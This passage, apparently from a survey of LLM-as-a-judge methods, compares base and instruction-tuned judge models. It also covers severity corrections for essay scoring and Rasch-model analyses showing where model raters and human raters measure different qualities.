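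They grouped the criteria by how this agreement changes as models become more capable. On criteria where agreement keeps rising, tuned judges led base judges by 0.034 on average. The lead was 0.036 where agreement is already high and 0.008 where it levels off early. It varied greatly between pairs of tuned and base models. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B led its base by 0.123 on the first group, while the base Qwen2.5 32B was slightly ahead of its tuned version on all three.

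These differences are small, but the comparison favours the tuned judges because the reference labels come from other tuned models. If base models scored a slightly different quality from tuned models in general, this measure would count that difference as worse performance. The base models put at least 99% of their probability on YES and NO, yet the share of criteria with usable labels ranged from 49% to 94%. On the rest, a base model gave every text the same label or varied its answers much less than its tuned version did.

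The study also compares the effect of the weights with that of the prompt format. It first classified about 1,270 criteria by the shape of their curves. Adding the base models' results changed the classification of 319 criteria. Adding the tuned models' plain-text results instead changed 430, even though the analysis already included those models' chat-prompt results. For these classifications, changing a tuned judge's prompt format mattered at least as much as adding its base model.

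*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) found a much larger gap between base and tuned judges. A 12-billion-parameter base model failed the study's validity check in all three tasks, while its tuned version passed. The researchers used expected scores for both models, which gave the base model's scores a real spread. They conclude that the comparison can't separate the ability to act as a judge from what tuning taught the model about the field.

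When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked models which of two real stories was more creative, the spread of preferences grew from the base to the final model, from 0.14 to 0.25 in OLMo-2 and from 0.16 to 0.34 in Zephyr. The wider spread could be mostly a change of scale, but the final models also depended more on display order and more strongly preferred longer stories. When asked which story was better, the final OLMo-2 model instead preferred shorter stories more strongly than its base did. Rescaling cannot remove a length preference, because the preference changes the order of stories that differ in length.

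### What a severity correction removes

A severity correction subtracts one number from every score a judge gives under one prompt. Sunkavalli estimated this number from 100 essays with human scores and tested it on other essays. The root-mean-square error fell from 191 to 160 points. Matching the spread of the scores as well as their average reduced it to 154. Some of the remaining error comes from the human scores, which had no second rater to check them.

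The effect on pass/fail decisions was much larger. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed by the human score but initially failed by Nova Lite's. The correction reduced these wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

Differences in severity between judges accounted for 16.7% of the total variance in scores, and subtracting each judge's average removes them. Differences between runs of the same judge accounted for 7.8%, and averaging over runs reduces them. Another 14.3% came from judges ranking the essays differently or leaving different gaps between their scores, which neither step removes.

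Part of this last share may still come from differences in scale. In two of the four sets of English essays, all 11 judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, which compressed the scores. A correction with a slope can fix this, but the pattern was absent in the third set and reversed in the fourth, so the slope has to be estimated from the same kind of essay. Compression also appears when judges choose between labels. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), models more often labelled both correct and contradictory answers "partially correct" when the answers were hard to grade. No later correction can separate two kinds of answer that received the same written label, though the label probabilities might.

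Differences that depend on the criterion are stronger evidence that a judge understands the task differently. Sachdeva and Boudol allowed each model's severity to vary by item and found 30 significant departures among 90 combinations of model and item. Chance would produce about nine at the loosest significance level they marked. All nine models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but were generally more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. The researchers' reading of individual comments suggests the models took the severe items more literally than people did.

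Even so, a scale built only from the models' ratings ordered the comments by hatefulness much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the same rating on the genocide item would mean something different from a model than from a person. For the three most severe items, the thresholds between ratings were also out of order, so some middle ratings were never the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. Averaging such ratings as if they were evenly spaced would be hard to justify, whatever the judge's severity.

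Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, examined what remains in ratings after the Rasch model accounts for severity. They fitted it separately to people's and 17 language models' ratings of 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The two groups' estimates of overall quality correlated at 0.37. The researchers also measured how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion departed from the Rasch model's predictions. These departures correlated at only 0.15 between the groups, and the language models' largest departures were concentrated in factual consistency.

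The large departures on consistency could mean that the judges treat consistency as a separate quality, since the Rasch model gives each summary one quality for all four criteria. They could also mean that small models often miss factual errors. Restricting the comparison to expert raters and larger models raised the rank correlation for quality from 0.37 to 0.69 but left the correlation for departures at 0.09. With only three experts, noise alone could keep that correlation low.

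The image judges studied by Choi and colleagues show the clearest sign of measuring a different construct from people. Their ratings were highly reliable but barely correlated with people's. On one set of edited images, the quality implied by the judges' ratings levelled off or fell as the human rating rose, a pattern that subtracting a constant cannot correct. On text tasks, the correlations with people were 0.2 to 0.5, and the judges' estimates generally rose with the human ratings. Choi and colleagues interpret the text results as a difference of scale and the image results as evidence that judges and people rate different qualities. But the text correlations are low enough that judges and people may differ in both ways on those tasks too.

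The same reasoning applies to two prompts for one judge. A researcher could first match the average and spread of the scores under both prompts, then check whether the remaining differences recur with paraphrases of each prompt. Differences that disappear are specific to one wording. If differences recur and vary with a property of the texts, such as length, the judge probably weights that property differently under the two prompts, so the scores measure different mixtures of qualities.
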